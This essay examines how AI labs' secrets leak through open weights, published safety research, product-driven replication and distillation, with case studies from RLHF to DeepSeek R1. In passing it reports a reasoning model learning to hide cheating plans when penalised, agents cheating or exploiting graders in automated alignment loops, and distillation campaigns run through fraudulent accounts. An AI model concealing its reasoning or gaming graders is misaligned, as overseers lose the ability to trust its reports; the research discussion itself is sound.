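Different labs often find the same things. After DeepSeek published its report on R1, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, congratulated it on having independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI had kept those ideas to itself for months, but DeepSeek's report made them available to everyone. A closed lab's secret therefore lasts only until one open developer finds it and publishes it, even if several other closed labs have found it and kept quiet.

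Open weights also give every rival a better starting point. A small company can download a strong model and improve it without paying for the most expensive stage of training. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. According to Epoch AI, the 32-billion-parameter version then scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition, not far below R1's 79.8%.

This limits how far ahead any closed lab can be. If the best open model is four months behind the leader, Epoch AI's average for early 2026, then anyone with the hardware to run it is at most four months behind in the abilities they can use. Yudkowsky's careful team would need a lead of at least twelve months over all its careless rivals, and keeping all of its own research secret would not give it one. Still, using a model is easier than building its successor. A group that downloads Kimi K3 doesn't acquire Moonshot's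 researchers or computing cluster, and it may fall behind again when the next closed models appear.

Closed labs also benefit from open releases. Epoch AI points out that labs with a lot of computing power can copy those with less, especially if the smaller labs' models are open. If GRPO makes every lab's training more efficient by the same factor, a lab with ten times its rival's computing power keeps that tenfold advantage. The closed lab can also combine the published method with its own unpublished ones. Open developers may therefore help the leading labs more than they threaten them, at least when computing power is scarcer than ideas. This is hard to confirm because closed labs seldom say which published methods they have adopted.

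A published method is most useful to those who can afford to train a large model, including the closed labs, while released weights are most useful to those who can't, since OpenAI and Anthropic have little use for a model weaker than their own. If the frontier labs agreed to keep their methods secret, they could slow one another down, but the agreement would not affect a strong model that someone outside it had already put on Hugging Face.

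## When published safety research advances capabilities

Labs that withhold their weights and training methods still publish a good deal of safety research, and some of it helps people build more capable models. A capability spillover is a gain in AI capability from research done or published for safety reasons. Research closure can keep rivals from reading about the research and using it to improve their models, but the lab that did the research may still use it to improve its own.

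Labs have better reasons to publish safety research than their other work. A safety method protects people from a rival's model only if the rival adopts it, and outsiders need to know how a safety test works to find its mistakes. Safety papers also attract researchers and give a company something to show regulators. Anthropic's rule of generally not publishing capabilities research still allows it to publish safety research.

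Safety and capabilities research are hard to separate because a better-behaved model is usually also a better product. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) contrast AI with ordinary computing, where engineers can more easily tell whether a change improves speed or security. They point out that if speed and security were as closely connected as capability and safety are in AI, a company could present a faster program as security research.

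### How much companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a study from the Social Science Research Council, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, or about one in eight. It covered five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies account for 383 of the safety papers, or 32.5%. If each institution gets credit only for its share of a paper's authors, the companies' combined total falls to 255, or nearly one a week, but their share rises to 37%.

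Safety made up about 16% of the companies' research on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities did.

These figures measure how much safety research the companies release but not how much of it advances capabilities. The study sorted the papers using keywords and a language model. Its definition of alignment research includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so a paper on making a chatbot more helpful could count as safety research. The data also seem to omit the full version of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations and probably did more for capabilities than any other safety paper of the period.

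### Human feedback

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed in a 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula, because a system that pursues a badly written formula may do something its makers never wanted.

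1. A person compares two samples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each sample a score r, and it predicts that the person will prefer sample A to sample B with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If A scores 2 points more than B, the probability is about 88%.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the system to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly.

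In the 2017 experiments, which used Atari games and simulated robots, people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, little enough to make human feedback practical.

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and published the result, InstructGPT, in early 2022. Its contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. But the method mostly made existing abilities easier to use. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests until OpenAI mixed some of the original training back in.

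OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. Two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. People who worry about spillovers often cite ChatGPT as their main example, because it set off a race among the large technology companies.

Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need a model that can learn from human judgments. He thought RLHF had added little commercial value so far, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

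Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that the product had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano thought the free and convenient chat interface mattered more. They then found that they disagreed less about the size of the effect than they had thought. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

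The commenters relied on two comparisons. OpenAI had trained one GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with full RLHF. Christiano had seen tests in which the successor was only modestly better, though OpenAI may have changed other things too. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted some of its users in February 2023. He thought it was not viable as a product and that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but the claim about training rested on another forum member's guess. RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better, but this evidence is too weak to show by how much.

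One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good, and that if they wouldn't have, it sped up capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something earlier has effects even if it would have happened eventually. This is correct, but it applies equally to the benefits and the harms, so someone who discounts the harm because rivals would soon have found the method must also discount the safety benefit.

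Other labs would probably have developed RLHF within a year or two. Researchers had trained systems on human preferences before 2017, and Anthropic and DeepMind both published chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. But the chatbots were hardly independent discoveries. Two of Anthropic's founders had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on human feedback for language models, was a senior author of DeepMind's chatbot paper.

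Keeping InstructGPT secret would not have prevented most of this spillover, because OpenAI could still have released ChatGPT. The paper mainly helped the companies that followed OpenAI. By July 2023 Meta had trained Llama 2's chat models with RLHF, using more than a million human comparisons.

### Feedback from AI models

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, replaced many of them with a model's own judgments.

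1. The model answers a provocative request, then criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The improved model writes pairs of answers to further requests, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle.
3. These choices train a reward model, and the rest works like RLHF. Anthropic still used human comparisons to judge helpfulness.

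Anthropic had real safety reasons for the work. It wanted people to be able to read the principles behind a model's behaviour, and it wanted a way to supervise systems whose answers are too many or too hard for people to check. It also wanted a harmless model that would explain its objections instead of evading the question.

The same method makes it cheaper to train models for purposes unrelated to safety. In 2023 Google researchers compared AI feedback with human feedback on summarising text. Readers preferred summaries from the model trained with AI feedback to those from an ordinary fine-tuned model 71% of the time. For the model trained with human feedback, the figure was 73%. The researchers estimated that AI feedback cost less than a tenth as much as human feedback. In its December 2024 report on its V3 model, DeepSeek described using Constitutional AI, which its competitor Anthropic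 had classified as safety research. DeepSeek used V3's own votes as feedback on questions without a clear right answer, and wrote that this significantly improved V3's results on subjective evaluations.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper probably gave rivals the method a few months before they would have found something similar themselves. That same month, academic researchers published Self-Instruct, a method for training a model on instructions and answers it wrote itself. DeepMind had already trained its chatbot to follow written rules, with people judging whether it broke them. Once models could judge text reasonably well, using them in place of human raters was an obvious way to save money.

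### Grading the steps of an argument

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in May 2023, is harder to classify as safety research. It compared two ways of training a reward model on mathematics. Outcome supervision trains the model only on whether the final answer is right. Process supervision trains it on people's judgments of every step, so a mistaken step earns no credit even if the final answer is right.

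The process-trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. Four steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97 give a score of 0.56, so a single doubtful step lowers the score considerably. OpenAI had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and used different methods to choose one for each problem.

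| How the method chose a solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common final answer | 69.6% |
| Reward model trained on outcomes | 72.4% |
| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% |

The safety argument for process supervision was that it rewards reasoning people have approved, which gives a model less incentive to reach the right result by means nobody would accept. Safety methods often make a model perform worse, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI said process supervision had a negative alignment tax because it also improved performance, and hoped other developers would adopt it for that reason. It released all 800,000 of its step labels.

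DeepMind had published the basic idea six months earlier. It found that grading steps in simpler school mathematics barely improved the final answers but greatly reduced faulty reasoning behind correct ones. OpenAI then showed that the method improved final answers on harder problems, and released the data publicly.

The paper's connection to later reasoning models is weaker than it looks. Hunter Lightman, its first author, went on to work on o1, but OpenAI has not said whether it graded o1's steps. DeepSeek reported a small benefit from step grading in the paper that introduced GRPO. A year later, it listed the approach among its failures with R1, explaining that steps are hard to define and check, and that a model can learn to exploit the grader. DeepSeek trained R1 by rewarding final answers instead. OpenAI's paper may have led some rivals to lose time on a method that did not scale well,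 though it encouraged them to invest in reasoning.

Scalable oversight originally meant finding ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use the term for process-based feedback and better performance in mathematics.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network computes its answers. In 2022 Anthropic published evidence that "induction heads" account for much of a language model's ability to learn from examples in its input. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a document mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats the word "Ada". A component in an early layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Lovelace" is marked "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, finds the word with that mark and predicts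 that "Lovelace" comes next.

Anthropic wanted to understand this mechanism to make models easier to inspect. In December 2022, researchers based mainly at Stanford used it to design an architecture called H3. They were working on state space models, which update a compact summary of a text as they read it. A transformer instead compares every word with every earlier word. When a text becomes 100 times longer, these comparisons take about 10,000 times as much computation, while the equivalent part of H3 takes less than 200 times as much.

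State space models before H3 were poor at language. A Stanford team tested them on small artificial tasks, one modelled on induction heads, and found that they could not reliably recall which word had followed an earlier one. H3 added components to do this and nearly matched a transformer of the same size. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, describes it as the first real example, to its author's knowledge, of interpretability research helping capabilities.

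A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* replied that other papers had also credited interpretability with an advance, but that none of these advances was known to have lasted as models grew. Later work has weakened this argument. Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, later invented Mamba, another state space architecture, with Albert Gu, and they also tested it on an induction task. AI21 Labs' Jamba models and several of Nvidia's Nemotron models combine Mamba layers with ordinary attention.

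Even so, Anthropic's research was a small part of this development. Work on state space models had begun earlier for other reasons, and the Stanford team also used an older memory test that revealed the same weakness. The team would probably have found that weakness without induction heads, perhaps a little later.

### Attempts to measure the overlap

Ren and colleagues tried to replace arguments about individual papers with statistics. They asked whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

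1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put each benchmark on the same scale. This gave a table of numbers, B.
2. They found the combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component (PC1). It captured 70.8% of the variation between models. Each model's capability score is its row of B multiplied by PC1.
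3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. A figure of 100% means that the order is identical, and −100% means that it is reversed.

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Some of the results for safety benchmarks were as follows.

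| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives answers that a judge likes | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| It recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| It answers very hard science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| It resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
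| It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its scores on these by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety, which the study calls "safetywashing". A better-designed benchmark can avoid this. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure without this component had a correlation of only 20.1%.

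adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented the findings on an online forum, where a commenter called nostalgebraist objected that the study confuses correlation with slope. A benchmark on which every model scores between 50% and 51% could rank them in perfect order of capability, but a company would gain almost nothing by scaling up. One of the study's authors replied that they had chosen correlation mainly to have a standard measure, and that it was a practical way to find out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

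A more important limitation for closure is that the study's correlations can't detect spillovers from safety research to greater capability. The study tests only the reverse, whether greater capability raises safety scores. Constitutional AI was meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, and resistance to jailbreaks had a low correlation with capability, but the method still gave rivals a cheaper source of feedback. A low correlation between a safety property and capability therefore doesn't mean that research on that property is safe to publish.

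Later studies found weaker links between safety and capability, mostly because they tested how models behave instead of what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether AI agents choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. It used that rating to measure capability, while Ren and colleagues had used it to measure alignment, which shows how hard it is to separate the two even when choosing a benchmark.

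*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. For the three benchmarks with enough data, it found no link between safety and success at agent tasks after adjusting for general knowledge. It also showed that small samples can mislead, since two of the benchmarks seemed to conflict across seven models (a correlation of −0.64) but not across 18 (+0.02).

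*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same capability usually rank models similarly, while those meant to test the same aspect of safety often don't. The researchers caution that this disagreement doesn't make the safety benchmarks bad, since safety may have many separate parts. But the disagreement makes a single figure for the overlap between safety and capability hard to interpret.

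### The dispute over publishing

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who both later worked on the safetywashing study, argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that researchers should judge safety work by its effect on the balance between safety and capability. A method that makes models somewhat safer but much more capable would fail this test, while removing a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses would pass easily. They proposed that authors fill in a worksheet for each paper, with a question about how the work might speed up progress in general capabilities. Conjecture's policy from the same year went further by restricting who could learn about a project, classifying information as secret, private or public.

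The main argument against such caution comes from Christiano's defence of RLHF. He expected safety research to contribute only a small part of all capabilities progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed anything up. The Social Science Research Council's count suggests that the share of people doing safety research may not be so small, at least under its broad definition of safety. Christiano also argued that slowing progress now would make later progress faster and more abrupt, as investors realised what the technology could do. If he is right, the same argument would also justify much ordinary capabilities research, so it doesn't favour safety papers in particular.

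On interpretability, the two sides share some ground. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that researchers should keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. He acknowledged that this would slow research, and suggested a network of people at different organisations who promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities and who share freely with one another. He left open whether the reasons for closure outweigh the reasons against it.

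*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argues that the answer depends in each case on how much the work helps alignment compared with capabilities. One commenter saw no reason to be especially cautious about interpretability, but agreed that researchers should withhold a result they strongly suspect would advance capabilities. He compared this with nuclear physicists who withheld some findings about reactor materials.

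Almost everyone in this debate would publish some safety research and withhold some, but they disagree about whether the researcher who wants to publish or the colleague who objects has to make the case. The four cases suggest that most spillovers are small, because rivals were close to the same idea, but that an occasional one may be large. The commenter who doubted H3's importance similarly said that a single important advance from interpretability could matter a great deal. This favours checking papers individually over setting a general rule for the field.

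### Automated alignment researchers

A recent Anthropic paper shows why such a check is needed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that works in a loop to find ways to train undesirable behaviour out of a model. The paper covers ten problems, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

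1. Four agents review the published research on the problem and write a shared survey.
2. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a training method and describe it in a short paper. A monitor reads their code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies a stronger model.
3. Each approved method trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the result on three to five safety benchmarks and rejects it if the model has become significantly worse at knowledge questions, mathematics or following instructions.
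5. The agents post their results to a shared forum and try again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score is the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. Because this mean multiplies the fractions together, a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, so agents can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

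The best methods reduced all ten problems on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

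Chen and colleagues also tried the system on a far stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, it brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Most of this loop is not specific to safety. Someone who wanted to improve a model's programming skills could replace the safety benchmarks with programming tests and leave the rest largely unchanged. The results might not carry over to the most expensive stage of training, since each experiment lasts only half an hour. The loop seems more likely to be useful in the later stages, when developers teach a model particular skills with relatively little data.

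The paper's discussion section covers alignment problems that nobody has a test for, agents that cheat, and problems that take days to appear, but not whether others could use the system to advance capabilities. According to the paper, alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. That suggests the same loop would work at least as well for capabilities research, and the code is public on GitHub.

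*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to expect an imbalance. Much alignment research depends on judgments that are hard to check, so automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. By contrast, a programming test usually shows at once whether a change has worked. A tool that performs best where results are easy to measure may therefore help capabilities more than the hardest parts of alignment.

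However, rivals already knew the general idea. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and the best-scoring ones are kept. It reported using AlphaEvolve to shorten Gemini's training time by 1%. Anthropic's paper adds useful details, such as a test in which removing the shared forum lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. But Anthropic ran each version of that test only once, and a well-funded lab could repeat it cheaply.

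### A test for a single paper

A lab can decide whether to publish a safety paper by asking three questions.

**Does it raise general performance?** The reviewer should consider both the paper's results and what the method could do with a different goal. A system that improves any score it is given counts as raising general performance, even if its authors gave it only safety scores.

The harm from publishing depends on how large the capability gain is and how much sooner rivals get it. Publishing a method that makes training 20% more efficient does little harm if rivals would have found it next month, but much more if they would have needed two years. Staff tend to overestimate how original their work is, so the reviewer should search for similar published work and find out whether recent recruits from other labs already knew of the method.

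The safety case for publishing is strongest when a finding requires other developers to change what they do. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that penalising a reasoning model for planning to cheat could teach it to hide its plans while continuing to cheat. The warning was useful only if other labs heard it, and it gave them no obvious way to build a stronger model.

Someone other than the authors should answer these questions, because the authors benefit from publishing. Ren and colleagues also warn that people often accept work as safety research simply because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it.

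| Work | Raises performance? | New to rivals? | Does safety need it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Yes, it makes models much more useful | Partly | Partly, since rivals' models had the same faults |
| Constitutional AI | Yes, by making feedback cheaper | For some months | The principles do, the training details less so |
| *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Yes, in mathematics | Partly | Only if rivals would adopt it for safety |
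| Induction heads | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, others had to check and extend it |
| OpenAI's warning about hidden cheating | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Automated alignment researchers | Probably, with different benchmarks | Only in the details | The findings do, the code less so |

If a paper's method hardly raises performance, or rivals already know it, the lab can publish the paper. If the method is new and raises performance, the lab should keep it internal when publishing it would do little for safety. When publishing it would help safety, the lab can often publish part of the work and restrict the rest. Anthropic could have published which alignment problems its agents fixed, how it tested them and how often they cheated, and shared the code only with safety researchers who agreed not to use it for capabilities. Outsiders would have found it harder to check the results, but rivals would have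 had to build the system themselves.

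## How rivals copy a lab that has told them nothing

A lab that restricts its papers, keeps its staff and guards its weights can still lose its lead because it sells a product. Rivals learn from the product that something is possible, then search until they find out how to do it. They can also query the product and train their own models on its answers.

### How GPT-3 spread

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how models like GPT-3 spread after OpenAI described it in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. Those 23 months are a poor measure of how long copying takes, since Meta's logbook of the project covers only about 11 weeks.

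OpenAI had published most of GPT-3's methods, so this was not a case of closure. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power. Cottier's findings suggest that, more than the methods, they lacked the knowledge that such a model would be so useful and that making it larger would improve it so predictably. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up other developers, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training tools. He estimated that publishing all of GPT-3's training settings saved a replicator only about 8% of the computing cost.

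For everyone outside the top labs, computing power was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Cottier estimated that total computing costs, including experiments, were about $49 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and about $6 million for Meta's OPT two years later. Better chips explain part of the drop. Latecomers also benefit from public software and from other people's mistakes.

Cottier also guessed that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, another developer would have taken about six months to make either discovery, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. His central guess matches the six months in the objection Yudkowsky described, but the range also includes the twelve-month lead that Yudkowsky's argument needs.

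Outsiders would have had trouble measuring OpenAI's lead at the time. DeepMind did not publish its Gopher paper until December 2021, a year after it had the model, so until then outsiders may have thought DeepMind was still behind.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI disclosed far less about its first reasoning model. When it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step, and that results improved with more training and with more time to think before answering. It published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning but did not describe the learning algorithm, the training problems or the model's size. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full version.

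Rivals had some warning. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI had suggested an interest in reasoning by publishing a paper on grading the steps of an argument and by hiring Noam Brown, known for his poker-playing programs. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on using more computation when a model answers.

DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model that November and released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. R1 was not quite as good, scoring 12.1 points lower on the combined benchmark score that Cloutier and colleagues calculated. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version in May, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

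Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1 and that OpenAI used 4 × 10^25 to train o1. Epoch calls the o1 figure speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little computation for the later training. The tenfold difference mostly reflects the efficiency of DeepSeek's base model, V3, which accounts for most of R1's computation. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the approximation C ≈ 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations before any training in reasoning. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that copying a breakthrough takes a tenth as much computation as making it.

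R1 is good evidence that a capable team can work out a hidden method in months once it knows what to aim for. DeepSeek had already published a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, before o1 appeared. It may also have used OpenAI's outputs, since OpenAI accused it of training on ChatGPT's answers. But it couldn't have copied o1's full reasoning directly, because OpenAI's product didn't display it.

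Rivals may even need less than four months. Epoch AI's analysis repeats a rumour, which it treats as not implausible, that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Anthropic may already have been working on something similar. OpenAI had also presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so if the rumour is true, the secret lasted longer than two weeks, but mostly before the launch.

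### A near-copy of AlphaFold 2

In one example from biology, the copiers had no product to query. DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, at a competition in late 2020, but described it only in outline. Researchers elsewhere knew that it used attention, as transformers do, that it compared related protein sequences, and that a single network handled every step from sequence to structure. They did not know its specific architecture, the measure of error DeepMind trained it to reduce, or the training tricks.

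A small academic team, led from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, built a rival to AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team published on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its own methods. Epoch AI, reading the numbers off a graph, reported that RoseTTAFold's predictions scored 80.3% on average for how well they matched the true protein shapes, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold used about half as much computation as AlphaFold 2, by a rough estimate.

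So an outline was enough to reproduce most of the performance. The missing ten points may partly reflect the details DeepMind kept back, though DeepMind also had more money and engineers. DeepMind could have kept its advantage only a little longer by waiting to publish, because a university group had nearly caught up.

Epoch AI compares such cases with the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. But it doubts that rediscovery can make up for having a tenth of the computing power. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working during those months. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy the leaders'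 methods.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a rival trains a "student" model to copy what a stronger "teacher" model does. This lets the rival skip part of the search, because it doesn't have to find out how the teacher's developer built those abilities.

1. The developer writes or collects a large number of prompts on the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty programs.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
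3. It usually discards bad answers. A program can run the code or check the final number.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability p, its error on that token is −log p. Raising p from 5% to 50% cuts the error from about 3.0 to 0.7.

Strictly speaking, distillation means training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If a teacher assigns 60% to "because" and 30% to "since", the student is trained on both numbers. A customer who buys answers sees only the word the teacher produced, so an outsider gets less training information from each token than the teacher's own developer could.

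A rival can also have the teacher grade the student's work against a list of criteria, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Or the teacher can generate tasks for the student to train on.

Developers routinely use distillation legitimately, mostly with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, which Epoch AI compares.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (mathematics competition) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA (hard science questions) |
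|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students lost more on some tests than on others. The 7-billion-parameter student was only 4.5 points behind its teacher on MATH, but more than 20 behind on the other two. On GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, the smallest student did little better than guessing. The difference in size is also larger than the table shows, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total.

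DeepSeek distilled R1 using only 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes roughly 8 × 10^20 operations, about 5,000 times fewer than R1 required. But the student was one of the Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. Distillation did not reduce that initial training, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations for this model, nearly as much as R1's total.

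### What a student doesn't learn

Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most useful shortcut for a developer with little computing power. It guesses that distillation can reduce the computation needed across a broad range of tasks several times over, but probably not tenfold. It admits that the evidence is patchy. For instance, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the reason.

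Small student models have a narrower range of abilities than their teachers, as the table suggests. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range. OpenAI's "mini" models are often worse than their larger versions at recalling facts. Test scores may also overstate what a student can do, because a developer can choose training prompts that resemble a well-known benchmark, and the student will then do better on that benchmark than in ordinary work.

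Reasoning is harder to copy than a style of answering. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning, with its own trial and error, to reason well in many settings. A company that distils can start from a better position, but it still has to build the environments in which its model practises and pay for the training.

A student model also rarely overtakes its teacher by imitation, so a rival that catches up through distillation needs its own ideas to get ahead. That would be some comfort to a lab that only wants to stay in front, but much less to Yudkowsky's careful team, which would be in danger from any rival close behind it.

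### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models and those of other American companies. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek had allegedly concentrated on reasoning and on using Claude as a grader, and Moonshot and MiniMax on programming and using software tools. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers, and reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

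The scale has grown since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects the figures.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | disclosed February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | disclosed February 2026 |
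| MiniMax | over 13 million | disclosed February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

The rows cover different periods and exchanges vary in length, so the table does not give a fair ranking. If each exchange has about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax collected more than 100 billion tokens, at least 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 billion tokens, which could improve a particular skill but is unlikely to explain everything DeepSeek had achieved by then.

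Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently passed almost 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers as its own Kimi model's, and kept at least some for training. It also says Alibaba used Claude to help with AI research, including the design of model architectures. If so, rivals can use a lab's model to help develop new methods even when the lab refuses to publish its own.

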